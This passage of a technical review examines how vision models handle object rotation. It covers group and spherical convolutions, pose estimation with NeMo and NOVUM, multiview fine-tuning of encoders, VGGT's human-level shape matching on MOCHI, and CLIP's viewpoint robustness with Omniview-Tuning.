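If the upright filter responds with r₀ = 3 and the same filter turned by 90 degrees responds with r₉₀ = 4, the response at 30 degrees is 3 cos 30° + 4 sin 30° ≈ 4.6, so no third filter is needed. When the image rotates, the vector (3, 4) rotates too, and its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, is invariant.

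The drawback is that the network can't process the two numbers separately. Most networks replace negative values with zero after each layer. This leaves (3, 4) unchanged, but a quarter turn changes the pair to (−4, 3), which then becomes (0, 3), reducing its length from 5 to 3. Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* that steerable networks need special operations that respect the rotation, whereas networks that store a separate response for each rotation can use the standard ones. They also show that a Fourier transform converts one kind of convolution into the other.

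Pixel grids also make rotation equivariance harder to achieve, because a square grid maps exactly onto itself only after turns in multiples of 90 degrees. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) traces many failures of equivariance to aliasing, in which detail too fine for the grid appears as a false coarse pattern. Common network operations create such detail, and the resulting pattern does not move correctly with the image when it shifts or turns. Aliasing makes even convolutional networks only approximately equivariant to shifts.

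### Why rotation in depth is different

Group convolution requires a rule for rotating the input. A photograph can be rotated in its own plane, but it lacks the depth information needed to compute an out-of-plane rotation, as the two-point example of a yaw showed. Howell and colleagues express this limit by saying that only the group of in-plane rotations, SO(2), acts on the image, and that this is a subgroup of the group of all three-dimensional rotations, SO(3).

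No fixed operation on pixels can correctly predict how every object will look after it rotates in depth. A bus and a life-size cardboard cutout of its front can produce the same photograph, but after a yaw of 90 degrees, the bus shows a row of windows and the cutout shows a thin strip. A fixed operation gives one output for each input, so it can't produce both views.

A network that was exactly invariant to out-of-plane rotation for every possible object would have to give every picture the same output. This is because any two pictures, such as a bus and a kettle, could be painted on opposite sides of the same sign, and rotating the sign would replace one with the other. Useful tolerance to out-of-plane rotation therefore requires information about which shapes are likely, which a network can only get from data.

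### Ways around the limit

One solution is to start from three-dimensional data. *Spherical CNNs* (Cohen, Geiger and colleagues, 2018) and *Learning SO(3) Equivariant Representations with Spherical CNNs* (Esteves, Allen-Blanchette and colleagues, 2017) developed convolution on a sphere at about the same time. Esteves and colleagues surround a 3D model of an object with a sphere and record the distance to the model's surface in each direction, so rotating the object rotates the pattern on the sphere. The network rotates its filters over the sphere, much as an ordinary network slides them over a picture, then averages over the sphere to get a description that does not change with rotation.

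No grid on a sphere lines up with itself after every rotation, so both groups compute the convolution with a version of the Fourier transform. Cohen and colleagues keep a response for every three-dimensional rotation of a filter. Esteves and colleagues use filters made of concentric rings, which look the same when they spin about their center. Using these filters discards one of the three rotation angles but can make the convolution about ten times faster.

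Both groups tested object naming. Esteves and colleagues used a much smaller network, trained without rotated examples, and came close to the best results of the time in classifying and retrieving 3D models. But the input was the complete shape, including the back, so hidden surfaces were not a problem.

*Image to Sphere* predicts an object's orientation from a photograph. An ordinary convolutional network extracts features from the image, and the program projects them along parallel lines onto the half of a sphere that faces the camera, leaving the other half empty. Spherical convolution then compares this pattern with a learned filter at every rotation, and the output is a probability for each possible orientation. If a mug's handle is out of sight, the network can spread the probability over all the orientations that would hide it.

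The guarantee that features rotate with the object applies only once they are on the sphere. The ordinary network before that stage must learn from examples to produce features that move correctly across the half-sphere when, for instance, a car turns in depth.

Howell and colleagues worked out which ways of mapping an image onto a sphere make geometric sense. If the picture turns by 30 degrees, the pattern on the sphere must turn by 30 degrees about the line of sight:

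Φ(hf) = hΦ(f)

Here f is the feature map, h is an in-plane rotation and Φ is the mapping. Induced representations, a standard way to extend the action of a small group to a larger group that contains it, provably generate every linear mapping with this property. The network can therefore learn its mapping, and the features can cover the whole sphere.

Both methods estimate an object's pose but don't identify the object. On photographs from PASCAL3D+, the median error averaged over 12 categories was 9.8 degrees for *Image to Sphere*, 9.2 for the learned mapping, and 9.4 for a method without spherical layers. Boats and tables account for the learned mapping's entire improvement over *Image to Sphere*. Howell and colleagues suggest that using the whole sphere could help with bicycles and chairs, whose far sides are partly visible, but the error for each fell by only 0.1 degrees.

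Built-in symmetry made a much larger difference when data were scarce. On rendered geometric solids, researchers scored networks by the logarithm of the probability density they assigned to the correct orientations. With 100,000 training images per shape, a network without spherical layers beat *Image to Sphere* by 4.10 to 3.41. With 10,000, *Image to Sphere* scored 2.98 and the other network −7.94.

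Dupont, Bautista and colleagues (2020), in *Equivariant Neural Rendering*, have the network build something it can turn. An encoder f converts one image into a 32 × 32 × 32 grid of features, z = f(x). The program rotates this grid with an ordinary rotation matrix R, and a second network g renders it as a picture. For training, the researchers need two images of the same scene, x₁ and x₂, and the rotation between them. They minimize

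‖x₂ − g(Rz₁)‖ + ‖x₁ − g(R⁻¹z₂)‖

so each image, once encoded and turned, must reproduce the other. The features don't have to describe a recognizable shape, as long as they turn like one.

Dupont and colleagues tested the method only on producing new views, not on naming objects or estimating pose. From one picture of an unfamiliar chair, it drew plausible views from other sides. Views of mountains were sharp near the original viewpoint and blurred far from it, probably because many backs are compatible with one front and the network averages over them. It also failed when the camera rolled in a way absent from training, although this is an in-plane rotation. Rotating the grid is exact apart from interpolation, but the encoder and renderer are ordinary networks that have only learned to be consistent with that rotation.

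| Method | Input | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Group convolution (Cohen and Welling) | Images | Naming |
| Spherical convolution (Cohen and colleagues) | 3D models, molecules | Naming, predicting molecular energy |
| Spherical convolution (Esteves and colleagues) | 3D models | Naming, retrieval, alignment |
| *Image to Sphere* | Images | Pose estimation |
| Induced representations (Howell and colleagues) | Images | Pose estimation |
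| Rotating feature grid (Dupont and colleagues) | Images | Drawing new views |

The methods that handle rotation in depth from a single image have therefore not been tested on naming objects, the task classifiers fail at when shown an overturned bus. Good pose estimates are weak evidence that these methods would help with naming.

### What built-in symmetry costs

Full invariance discards information that may be useful. A network that is exactly invariant to half turns cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9 when one is a rotated copy of the other, regardless of training. Where objects are usually upright, their orientation also helps identify them.

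Vadgama and colleagues measured how much it helps a network to know which way an object faces. Their networks labeled the parts of objects, such as a chair's legs, in point clouds. On upright objects, a rotation-equivariant network had an overlap score of 84.3 out of 100. Telling it which way the object faced raised the score to 85.4, about the same as the 85.2 of a network not built to respect rotation. A stricter design that used only the distances between points, and so couldn't keep track of direction, scored 79.1. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from discarding direction too early, as in Cohen and Welling's digit experiment, and not from equivariance itself.

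The other drawback of these networks is the computation they require. Esteves, Slotine and Makadia (2023), in *Scaling Spherical CNNs*, note that spherical convolution takes more computation than ordinary convolution, which had confined it to small problems. They adapted it to modern processors and got leading results in predicting several molecular properties and competitive results in weather forecasting. In *Image to Sphere*, the number of operations grows with the square of the network's maximum angular resolution.

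### Whether it still pays at scale

Many designers of large scientific models have stopped building rotational symmetry into their networks. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had this symmetry built in, while AlphaFold 3 learns it from randomly rotated training examples. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that several other models have followed, because training on rotated examples performs about as well with simpler code and less computing. These models are transformers that work on molecules and materials, and their inputs contain three-dimensional coordinates. A program can apply any rotation to those coordinates exactly and with almost no computation, but it can't do the same for a bus in a photograph.

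Image classifiers can also acquire some equivariance without any special design. Gruver and colleagues measured how fast a network's output departs from perfect equivariance as an image starts to move or turn:

error = the limit, as t approaches 0, of [g₋ₜ f(gₜx) − f(x)] / t

Here gₜ is a shift or rotation by a small amount t, and g₋ₜ undoes it in the output. Across hundreds of trained classifiers, larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. Vision transformers were often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, which have this property built in. But the reported link with accuracy is for shifts, and the measure covers only tiny changes to ordinary photographs, so a classifier could score well and still fail to recognize a bus turned by 90 degrees.

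Other measures give more mixed results. In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), larger models often scored lower on equivariance to changes such as hue. Data augmentation has a more consistent effect than model size. *SEIS* (2026) reports that training a small convolutional network on rotated and otherwise distorted images raised the equivariance score of its deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62.

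The most careful comparison at different scales is *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024). It trained transformers with and without built-in rotation equivariance to predict how solid objects move and collide, using 400,000 simulated scenes. With little data, the equivariant transformer did much better, but data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary transformer trained on the same scenes thousands of times.

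With unlimited data, the equivariant transformer still had about half the error at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The fitted curves, with C for the number of operations, are

ordinary: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

Brehmer and colleagues measured computing in theoretical operations. By that measure the equivariant model's advantage looks large, since on the first curve an ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computing to halve its error. But models with equal operation counts differed by up to a factor of ten in actual training time, partly because the equivariant software used the processors less efficiently, and this difference could cancel most of the benefit.

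It is also uncertain whether the advantage lasts. Taken literally, the curves imply that it shrinks from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest and disappears near 10²⁷ operations. But the exponents are uncertain enough that it might not shrink at all. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim about budgets beyond those they tested.

Built-in symmetry has a much clearer advantage when training covers only some orientations. In Vadgama and colleagues' part-labeling test, the ordinary network's score fell from 85.2 to 31.6 when the objects were randomly rotated, while the equivariant network's stayed at 84.2. A much wider version of the ordinary network, which took ten times as long to train, still scored only about 33 on rotated objects. Because these networks had learned from aligned objects, the result shows that size can't replace missing orientations, but it doesn't show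 that augmentation would have failed.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) draws the same distinction with small networks. Augmenting the training data with every rotation closed the gap in task performance, but the ordinary network never became exactly equivariant. The paper argues that real training sets usually cover only some of the possible orientations, and that nothing in an ordinary network's design extends the symmetry to the rest.

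Standard tests can easily miss this weakness. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) found strongly preferred orientations in every benchmark dataset it examined, so a network can score well on held-out examples and still fail when those examples are rotated. Rotation augmentation substantially lowered test accuracy on only one of the datasets, ModelNet40, which consists of 3D models.

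## Training with three-dimensional structure and multiple views

A single photograph lacks the depth information needed to predict how an object will look after it rotates, but training can supply some of that information. Designers can give a network a rough 3D model of each kind of object, or train it on several photographs of the same scene taken from different positions. Adversarial training with rendered views also exposes a network to many sides of an object, but doesn't provide information about which points correspond across views.

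### Analysis by synthesis

In analysis by synthesis, a program recognizes an object by finding the object and pose whose rendering best matches the image. It estimates a pose, renders the object in that pose, compares the result with the image, and improves the estimate. Shepard and Metzler's participants described a similar process, in which they imagined turning one object until it lined up with another.

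Comparing a photograph with a rendering pixel by pixel works badly. A photograph of a red hatchback differs from a rendering of a blue sedan almost everywhere, even when the pose is right. The program would need a detailed model of every kind of car, and its search could get stuck at a wrong pose where small adjustments only make the match worse. *NeMo* (Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) avoids these problems by rendering features instead of colors. It represents each category with a mesh, a surface made of connected points, and stores a feature vector at each point. The mesh can be very coarse. In one version, a box with about 1,100 points represents every car.

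The researchers train the program on photographs labeled with the object's pose, which determines where each point of the box falls in the picture. The feature stored at the front tire comes from the front tires of many cars, so it depends little on the car's color or model. Training also makes the features of different points distinct from one another and from those of the background.

To estimate the pose of a car in a new photograph, the program follows four steps:

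1. A convolutional network converts the photograph into a grid of features.
2. The program renders the box's features at 144 poses, combining 12 directions around the car, four heights and three in-plane rotations.
3. It picks the pose whose rendering is closest to the photograph's features.
4. It adjusts this pose in small steps to reduce the remaining error.

In simplified form, the error for a pose m is

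error(m) = Σ (covered positions) min(‖fᵢ − θᵢ(m)‖², ‖fᵢ − β‖²) + Σ (other positions) ‖fᵢ − β‖²

where fᵢ is the photograph's feature at position i, θᵢ(m) is the box feature that falls there, and β is a typical background feature. The minimum lets the program ignore things that block the view. If a tree hides a car door, the tree's features probably match the background better than the door. The tree then adds the same error whether or not the box covers it, so it can't pull the estimate toward a wrong pose.

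### Hidden parts and unseen directions

Wang and colleagues tested NeMo on photographs from PASCAL3D+, partly covering some of them with pictures of other objects. The table shows how often each method estimated the pose to within 30 degrees. StarMap locates landmark points on the object, and the ResNet-50 networks treat ranges of angles as labels to choose from.

| Share of the object hidden | NeMo, one box per category | StarMap | ResNet-50, one network per category |
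|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| 20–40% | 76.0% | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| 40–60% | 63.9% | 47.2% | 58.4% |
| 60–80% | 46.8% | 22.9% | 43.1% |

NeMo was slightly worse when the whole object was visible and better when part of it was hidden, though its lead over ResNet-50 was modest. A more detailed mesh did no better than the box, perhaps because simplifying the original meshes removed important parts.

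The researchers also trained the methods on cars seen from some directions and tested them on cars seen from others. NeMo estimated the pose to within 30 degrees for 97.8% of cars seen from the withheld directions, almost the same as for directions used in training. StarMap did so for 77.6% and the ResNet-50 networks for 52.5% to 55.3%. The comparison with ResNet-50 isn't quite fair, because those networks choose among ranges of angles, and the withheld ranges were never correct answers in training. StarMap is the better comparison, and NeMo's lead over it grew when estimates had to be within 10 degrees (78.8% against 34.2%).

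By contrast, the networks of Cooper and colleagues generalized poorly to new out-of-plane rotations. The box gives each feature an approximate depth, so the program can calculate where the feature will move when the car turns, without learning this from photographs of cars at every angle. But it must still learn the features from photographs that show them. A network trained only on upright cars would have no features for the underside. The withheld views differed only in the direction around the car, so they didn't test views from below.

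NeMo requires a lot of labeling and computation. Someone has to label the pose in every training photograph, and training took three to five hours per category on six graphics processors. Estimating the pose in one photograph took about eight seconds. Accuracy also depends on the range of starting poses, falling from 86.7% to 54.9% when a similar version started from one pose instead of 144. In all these tests, the program also received the object's category, position and size, so the results don't measure how well it can name objects.

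### From estimating pose to naming

In principle, NeMo could classify an object by fitting every category's mesh to the photograph and choosing the one with the smallest error. Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *NOVUM* on OOD-CV, a dataset whose test photographs differ from the training images in a known way. NeMo correctly classified only 43.2% of the objects in unusual poses, fewer than any of the four ordinary networks they tested. Its training never required the features of a bus to differ from those of a train, so the wrong category's mesh could fit well.

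NOVUM, their own method, trains the features of all categories together and makes them distinct. It represents each category as a box made of about 1,100 small blurred blobs, each with its own feature vector. To name an object, it doesn't render anything. It compares the feature at each position in the photograph with all the stored features of a category and with a set of background features, keeps the best match, and adds up the results:

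score(category) = Σᵢ max(best match with the category, best match with the background)

Suppose a photograph has three positions, whose best matches are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for "bus", 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 for "car", and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for the background. The score is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 for "bus" and 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.8 for "car". The third position, perhaps a tree, matches the background best, so it adds 0.7 to both scores.

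The table gives naming accuracy on OOD-CV. Swin-T, a transformer, was the best of the ordinary networks.

| What is unusual | NOVUM | Swin-T | NeMo, extended to naming | Share of Swin-T's errors that NOVUM removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 88.1% | 71.4% | 43.2% | 58% |
| Shape | 83.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 52% |
| Context | 85.3% | 63.0% | 52.2% | 60% |
| Weather | 82.8% | 59.6% | 40.4% | 57% |
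| Texture | 90.1% | 61.4% | 45.5% | 74% |

NOVUM greatly improved naming in unusual poses, but it improved naming in fog or against odd backgrounds by about as much. This suggests that most of its advantage comes from matching many separate parts of an object rather than from anything specific to rotation. An experiment with the design is also consistent with this. Replacing the box with a sphere hardly changed accuracy, whereas using a single feature vector for each category cut it from 59.2% to 44.0% when 60% to 80% of the object was hidden. Jesslen and colleagues take this as evidence that geometry matters during training. But the single-vector version removed both the geometry and the many part features, so either or both could have caused the drop.

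The ordinary networks also learned to predict pose, so NOVUM's access to pose labels doesn't explain its lead. But Madan and colleagues had found that networks trained to predict both category and viewpoint do worse on combinations of the two that are missing from training, so learning to predict pose may have put the ordinary networks at a disadvantage.

NOVUM was much worse at estimating the poses of the objects in unusual poses. It does render the box for this task, and its estimates were within 30 degrees for only 24.8% of the objects, compared with 50.5% for ResNet-50. (The paper's pose scores aren't fully consistent, with one table giving 88.2% for ordinary photographs and another 90.1%.) A program can therefore name most objects in unusual poses without working out how they are turned, as Harris's patients could. Naming an object was also much faster, taking NOVUM 0.01 to 0.02 seconds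 on one graphics processor, compared with 0.21 seconds to estimate its pose.

NOVUM uses analysis by synthesis only to estimate pose. The version of NeMo that named objects by rendering them did badly, so these experiments don't show that rendering helps with naming. They also cover only 10 to 12 categories, and NOVUM needs pose labels for training.

### Fine-tuning image encoders on several views

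Another approach fine-tunes an existing image encoder, a network that converts pictures into features, on several views of the same scene. Encoders such as DINOv2 learn from single, unrelated images, so the same point on a chair can have different features in two photographs. Fine-tuning can make these features more alike.

*FiT3D*, the method in *Improving 2D Feature Representations by 3D-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2024), combines DINOv2's features from many photographs of a room into a three-dimensional model. It then renders the model's features from each camera position and trains DINOv2 to produce them from the single photograph taken there. Fine-tuning on 230 indoor scenes took 8.5 hours on one graphics processor. The new features improved depth estimation and the labeling of image regions, including on outdoor photographs. But accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs barely changed, going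 from 80.02% to 80.00%. The researchers had expected this, because classification relies mainly on a summary of the whole image, while their method changes the features of individual patches.

*Multiview Equivariance Improves 3D Correspondence Understanding with Minimal Feature Finetuning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains an image encoder to produce similar features for matching points in two rendered views of an object, without building a three-dimensional model. This raised the share of DINOv2's pose estimates that were accurate to within 3 centimeters and 3 degrees by 9.58 percentage points. The training also helped the encoder track points through a video and match parts of different objects in the same category.

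A single training step on two views of one object produced about half of the improvement in pose estimation, and even a plain hemisphere worked as the training object. One step more likely makes information that DINOv2 already had easier to use than teaches it how solid objects look from all sides. Part of the gain came from an extra layer the researchers added to combine neighboring patches. Their tests covered pose, tracking and matching, so they don't show whether the network got better at naming objects.

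Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025), in *Multi-View Foundation Models*, did test naming. They gave each ImageNet photograph a label based on the labeled photographs with the most similar features, without training a new classifier. They compared the original DINOv2 with their own method, which processes several views together, and with three earlier ones:

| Encoder | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
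| Original DINOv2 | 62.5% |
| Fine-tuned by Segre and colleagues | 58.0% |
| SnD, a method similar to FiT3D | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned by You and colleagues | 51.7% |
| FiT3D | 48.7% |

Every form of fine-tuning made naming worse. FiT3D's own experiments probably showed no such loss because they normally kept DINOv2's original features alongside the fine-tuned ones, and a trained classifier could rely on the originals.

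Training an encoder only to match points across views doesn't encourage it to preserve category information. If it gave every point in every image the same feature, its features would match perfectly across views but be useless. Training methods prevent this by also requiring different points to have different features, but the features of two different kettles can still become less similar. *DINOcular* (2026) reports that fine-tuning only on matching views made DINOv2-style features much worse for labeling image regions. Combining this objective with the original DINO training prevented this decline and also improved matching.

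Consistent features don't guarantee that an encoder represents shape either. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) found that DINOv2's features matched very well across views but were poor for inferring the overall three-dimensional structure of a scene. An encoder can match a wheel across two photographs because it looks like a wheel in both, without representing where it is in space.

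ImageNet photographs mostly show conventional views, so a fine-tuned encoder could become less accurate at naming the objects in them and still get better at naming an overturned chair. Testing the encoder on objects in unusual poses would show whether this kind of training narrows the gap with people. The closest result comes from the earlier experiment with 3D-printed objects, in which training for similar features across rotated images improved naming. That training also used the objects' names, which favored features that distinguish categories.

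### Matching shapes across views

Training on several views has had its clearest success at matching shapes. VGGT equaled people at picking the odd one out on MOCHI, a benchmark that Bonnen, Fu and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (2024). MOCHI has more than 2,000 sets of three images, two of one object and one of another. The objects include photographed household items, animals and airplanes on unrelated backgrounds, furniture without surface textures, and computer-generated shapes with no names. The images of furniture and other everyday objects without textures come from random points on a sphere around the object, so some of the views are unusual.

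MOCHI's scores are corrected for guessing:

normalized accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Scores are adjusted so that guessing among the three images, which is right 33% of the time, counts as zero. People averaged about 78%, equivalent to being right 85% of the time, across 35,000 trials with more than 500 participants. The largest DINOv2 model scored 44% and the largest CLIP model 33%, while MAE did no better than guessing. Scores rose slowly with model size. The smallest DINOv2 model tested scored 33%, and the largest has 13 times as many parameters.

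People took longer on harder trials, and DINOv2 tended to fail on the trials that took people longest. People had plenty of time to look back and forth between the images. The models converted each image into features separately, and a classifier then used the differences between the features to judge whether the two images showed the same object.

VGGT, the network trained to predict depth and camera position, takes several photographs of a scene at once, and any patch of one photograph can draw on information from every patch of the others. In 2026, Bonnen and colleagues tested it on MOCHI's images without further training. It matched people, scoring 83.0% to their 78.9%, while DINOv2-Large scored 28.5%.

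### Reading an answer from VGGT's confidence

VGGT has no output for "same object", so the researchers used its confidence in its own depth estimates. During training, the loss for a pixel with depth error e and confidence c is, leaving out a term for smoothness,

loss = c × e − α log c

where α is a constant. High confidence makes errors more costly, and low confidence has a cost of its own. The loss is lowest when c = α/e, so halving the error VGGT should expect doubles the best confidence. Depth is easier to estimate when two photographs show the same surface from different positions, so confidence should be higher for two views of one object than for pictures of different objects.

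The researchers ran VGGT on each pair of images in a trial and averaged its confidence over the pixels. They then averaged the scores of the pairs that include each image, and the image with the lowest average was the answer. For example, if the confidence is 8 for images A and A′, 5 for A and B, and 4 for A′ and B, the averages are 6.5 for A, 6 for A′ and 4.5 for B, so the answer is B.

This confidence also predicted which trials people found difficult. The researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by how much VGGT's confidence in the pair it judged to match exceeded its confidence in the other two pairs. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group with the smallest difference and 92.5% in the group with the largest. The correlation across groups was 0.83.

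The researchers compared people's response times with the earliest of VGGT's 24 later layers at which the features gave the right answer in that layer and every later one. People took about 3.2 seconds on trials that VGGT solved in the earliest layers and 4.2 seconds on those it solved in the latest. The correlation was 0.80, again across groups of trials.

Averaging over groups removes much of the variation between trials, so these correlations overstate how well VGGT predicts any single response. After the researchers accounted for confidence, the correlation between layer and response time was 0.16, which would explain less than 3% of the remaining variation. The result is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that VGGT and people solve the task in similar steps. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the same trials may simply be difficult for both. People gather information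 by moving their eyes between images, whereas VGGT processes all the images in a single pass.

### What explains VGGT's advantage

Bonnen and colleagues conclude that learning from multiple views is enough for human-level perception of three-dimensional shape. VGGT's score is strong evidence that a network can match shapes as well as people do without built-in knowledge of objects or geometry. The comparison with DINOv2 is weaker evidence that learning from multiple views explains that score, because the two models differ in more than their training.

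VGGT processes two images together, so it can search one image for each part of an object in the other. DINOv2 encodes each image separately, and the researchers compared a summary of each using cosine similarity. A summary may not record where each part was, even if the patch features do. The method of reading out the answer clearly matters, since DINOv2-Large scored 40% with a trained same-or-different classifier in the 2024 study, compared with 28.5% by cosine similarity in 2026, although the two studies averaged over trials differently. VGGT also begins with a DINOv2-Large encoder, so features of that kind probably contain much of the information VGGT's later layers use.

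Three other multi-view models, DUSt3R, MASt3R and π³, didn't reach human accuracy on the same images. Training on several views is therefore not enough to reach it, and VGGT's size, data or design must also matter. To isolate the effect of training on depth and camera position, researchers would need a network that has VGGT's design and processes both images together, but is trained on a different task.

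The result also doesn't apply to naming. Many MOCHI trials show two chairs or two lamps and require the observer to treat them as different objects, whereas a classifier has to give both chairs the same name. VGGT doesn't learn object names, and Segre and colleagues write that models such as VGGT and π³ gain geometric precision but lose category information found in DINOv2's features. VGGT could be used to name the object in a photograph by comparing the photograph with labeled ones. With ten stored views for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, this would take 10,000 comparisons per photograph, and it might still fail if, for example, a new kettle had a different shape from the stored ones.

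### Sideways photographs

VGGT and similar models explicitly learn how cameras and scenes are arranged in space, but they still depend somewhat on upright photographs. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) gave five such models sets of 12 photographs and measured how well they estimated the cameras' positions and directions. The researchers then rotated three photographs in each set by 90 degrees, left the images otherwise unchanged, and corrected each answer for the known rotation before scoring it. A model that handled in-plane rotation perfectly would therefore have scored as well as before.

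The score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of camera pairs that a model places correctly relative to each other, averaged over error limits from 0 to 30 degrees. The last column shows the loss in four other scenes for which a widely used benchmark already included sideways photographs.

| Model | All photographs upright | Loss with three sideways | Loss from the benchmark's own sideways photographs |
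|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω, a later version of VGGT | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| π³ | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| VGGT | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| MapAnything | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Depth Anything 3 failed almost completely on the sideways photographs in the benchmark. Camera pairs that included one scored 0.02, compared with 0.75 after the researchers turned those photographs upright. The model's confidence was of little use for detecting these failures, because it was lower for a sideways photograph than for an upright one from the same set in only 70% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

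VGGT, π³ and VGGT-Ω were much more tolerant, so a large loss isn't inevitable for this kind of model. But even their small losses show that learning geometry from many viewpoints doesn't automatically teach a network to handle in-plane rotation. The losses probably occur because most of these models' training photographs are upright too. Nine of the 12 photographs in the test stayed upright, which may have helped the models interpret the other three, and Shi and Gong scored only camera positions and directions. The test also doesn't show how the models would handle overturned objects, because a sideways photograph of a room is different from an upright photograph of a room with a chair lying on its side.

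The problem occurs in ordinary use because many phones store portrait photographs sideways, with a tag that records the rotation needed to display them upright. The standard software for four of the five models ignored this tag. A separate program that estimates the direction of gravity turned 97% of the sideways photographs upright and recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it corrected only 15% of upside-down photographs.

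## Image-text pretraining and multimodal models

Image-text pretraining needs only single photographs with captions, which websites contain by the billion, while training on several views requires more than one picture of each object. In 2024, the models that came closest to people at naming rotated objects were Google's two Gemini models, which were also trained on images and text. But these models are much better at naming a rotated object than at identifying how it is turned.

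### What captions can teach about viewpoint

CLIP and similar models learn with a contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image to its own caption rather than to the other captions in the same batch. Let s(i, k) be the cosine similarity between the features of image i and caption k, in a batch of N pairs. The loss for the images is

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

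where τ is a learned number that sets how much small differences in similarity count. A second term matches each caption to its image in the same way, and training reduces the average of the two.

Suppose a batch contains captioned photographs of a kettle and a bus, and the kettle photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 to the bus caption. With τ = 0.1, the fraction in the brackets is 0.73 and the kettle photograph's loss is 0.31. Raising the first similarity to 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.05.

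Image-text pretraining could produce viewpoint tolerance because people use the same word for a kettle whichever side they see. If one picture shows a kettle from the side and another shows one from above, training pulls their representations toward those of similar captions, and so toward each other. Nobody has to label the pose or know that the two pictures show the same kind of object.

However, sharing a caption pulls the two pictures together only weakly. If both have a similarity of 0.9 to the caption, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.62. If both have a similarity of 0.3, it could be as low as −0.82, and the loss could still be small as long as the other captions in the batch matched even less well. Ruan and colleagues add that slight differences in wording can become large differences in features, so matching images to captions may not bring the views of an object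 together.

Captions, like ordinary class labels, give one name to many views of an object, so their main advantage is the number and variety of images they make available. Most of those images still show conventional views. *Paparazzi* (2023) notes that image-text collections generally contain single, human-centric views of objects, and reports that CLIP represents different perspectives on the same object poorly. Captions also seldom mention which way an object faces, so a model can ignore orientation with little effect on its training loss.

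In earlier work, Abbas and Deny found CLIP less accurate on rotated objects than the size of its training set would suggest, and Michalkiewicz and colleagues found its features unstable at rare and accidental views. But better training data can help without any special treatment of viewpoint. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, MetaCLIP, a later model trained on 2.5 billion image-text pairs, averaged 62.7% on four sets of unusual views, compared with 48.0% for an original CLIP of the same design. Its lead was smaller on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where it scored 79.1% to CLIP's 75.4%.

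### Omniview-Tuning

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues tried to supply the missing views. They built MVCap from video frames and renderings of 3D models. It contains 4.6 million image-caption pairs showing about 100,000 objects from many sides. They then fine-tuned existing models on it with a method called Omniview-Tuning.

The method keeps the contrastive loss and adds a second term that pulls an object's views together. The program calculates a typical set of features for the object, giving more weight to views that resemble their neighbors. It then finds the five views farthest from these features and trains the model to bring them closer. This avoids comparing all 100 views of a rendered object with one another, which would take 4,950 comparisons. Like adversarial training, the method concentrates on the worst cases, but it picks them from existing images, so it needs no search with a neural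 radiance field. Leaving the other views alone also helps preserve what the model has already learned.

To limit the side effects further, the researchers froze the text encoder and nearly all of the image encoder. They added small trainable matrices to the image encoder's layers, a technique called LoRA. If a layer has a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of weights, LoRA can add the product of a 1,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 1,000 matrix, which means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Another module adjusts the final features, which are a mix of 90% encoder output and 10% module output. In the largest model, these additions came to 11.8 million trainable parameters out of 428 million.

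The table gives average zero-shot accuracy for MetaCLIP and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. The number after the slash is the width of each image patch in pixels, and L denotes a larger network than B. "Other shifted images" include sketches, artistic renditions and a newer set of ImageNet-style photographs.

| Model | Unusual views, before | Unusual views, after | Other shifted images, before | Other shifted images, after |
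|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP B/32 | 42.8% | 52.4% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| OpenCLIP B/16 | 46.4% | 56.6% | 53.6% | 52.9% |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | 53.4% | 62.3% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| MetaCLIP B/32 | 46.5% | 52.4% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
| MetaCLIP B/16 | 50.3% | 57.2% | 54.8% | 53.2% |
| MetaCLIP L/14 | 62.7% | 64.5% | 59.3% | 57.8% |

OpenCLIP gained about 9 to 10 points on unusual views. The paper's text reports that OpenCLIP lost 0.2 to 2.6 points on other shifted images, but the averages in the paper's results range from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.5. Some individual losses were larger than these averages. For example, OpenCLIP B/16 lost 7.9 points on artistic renditions and 5.5 on sketches.

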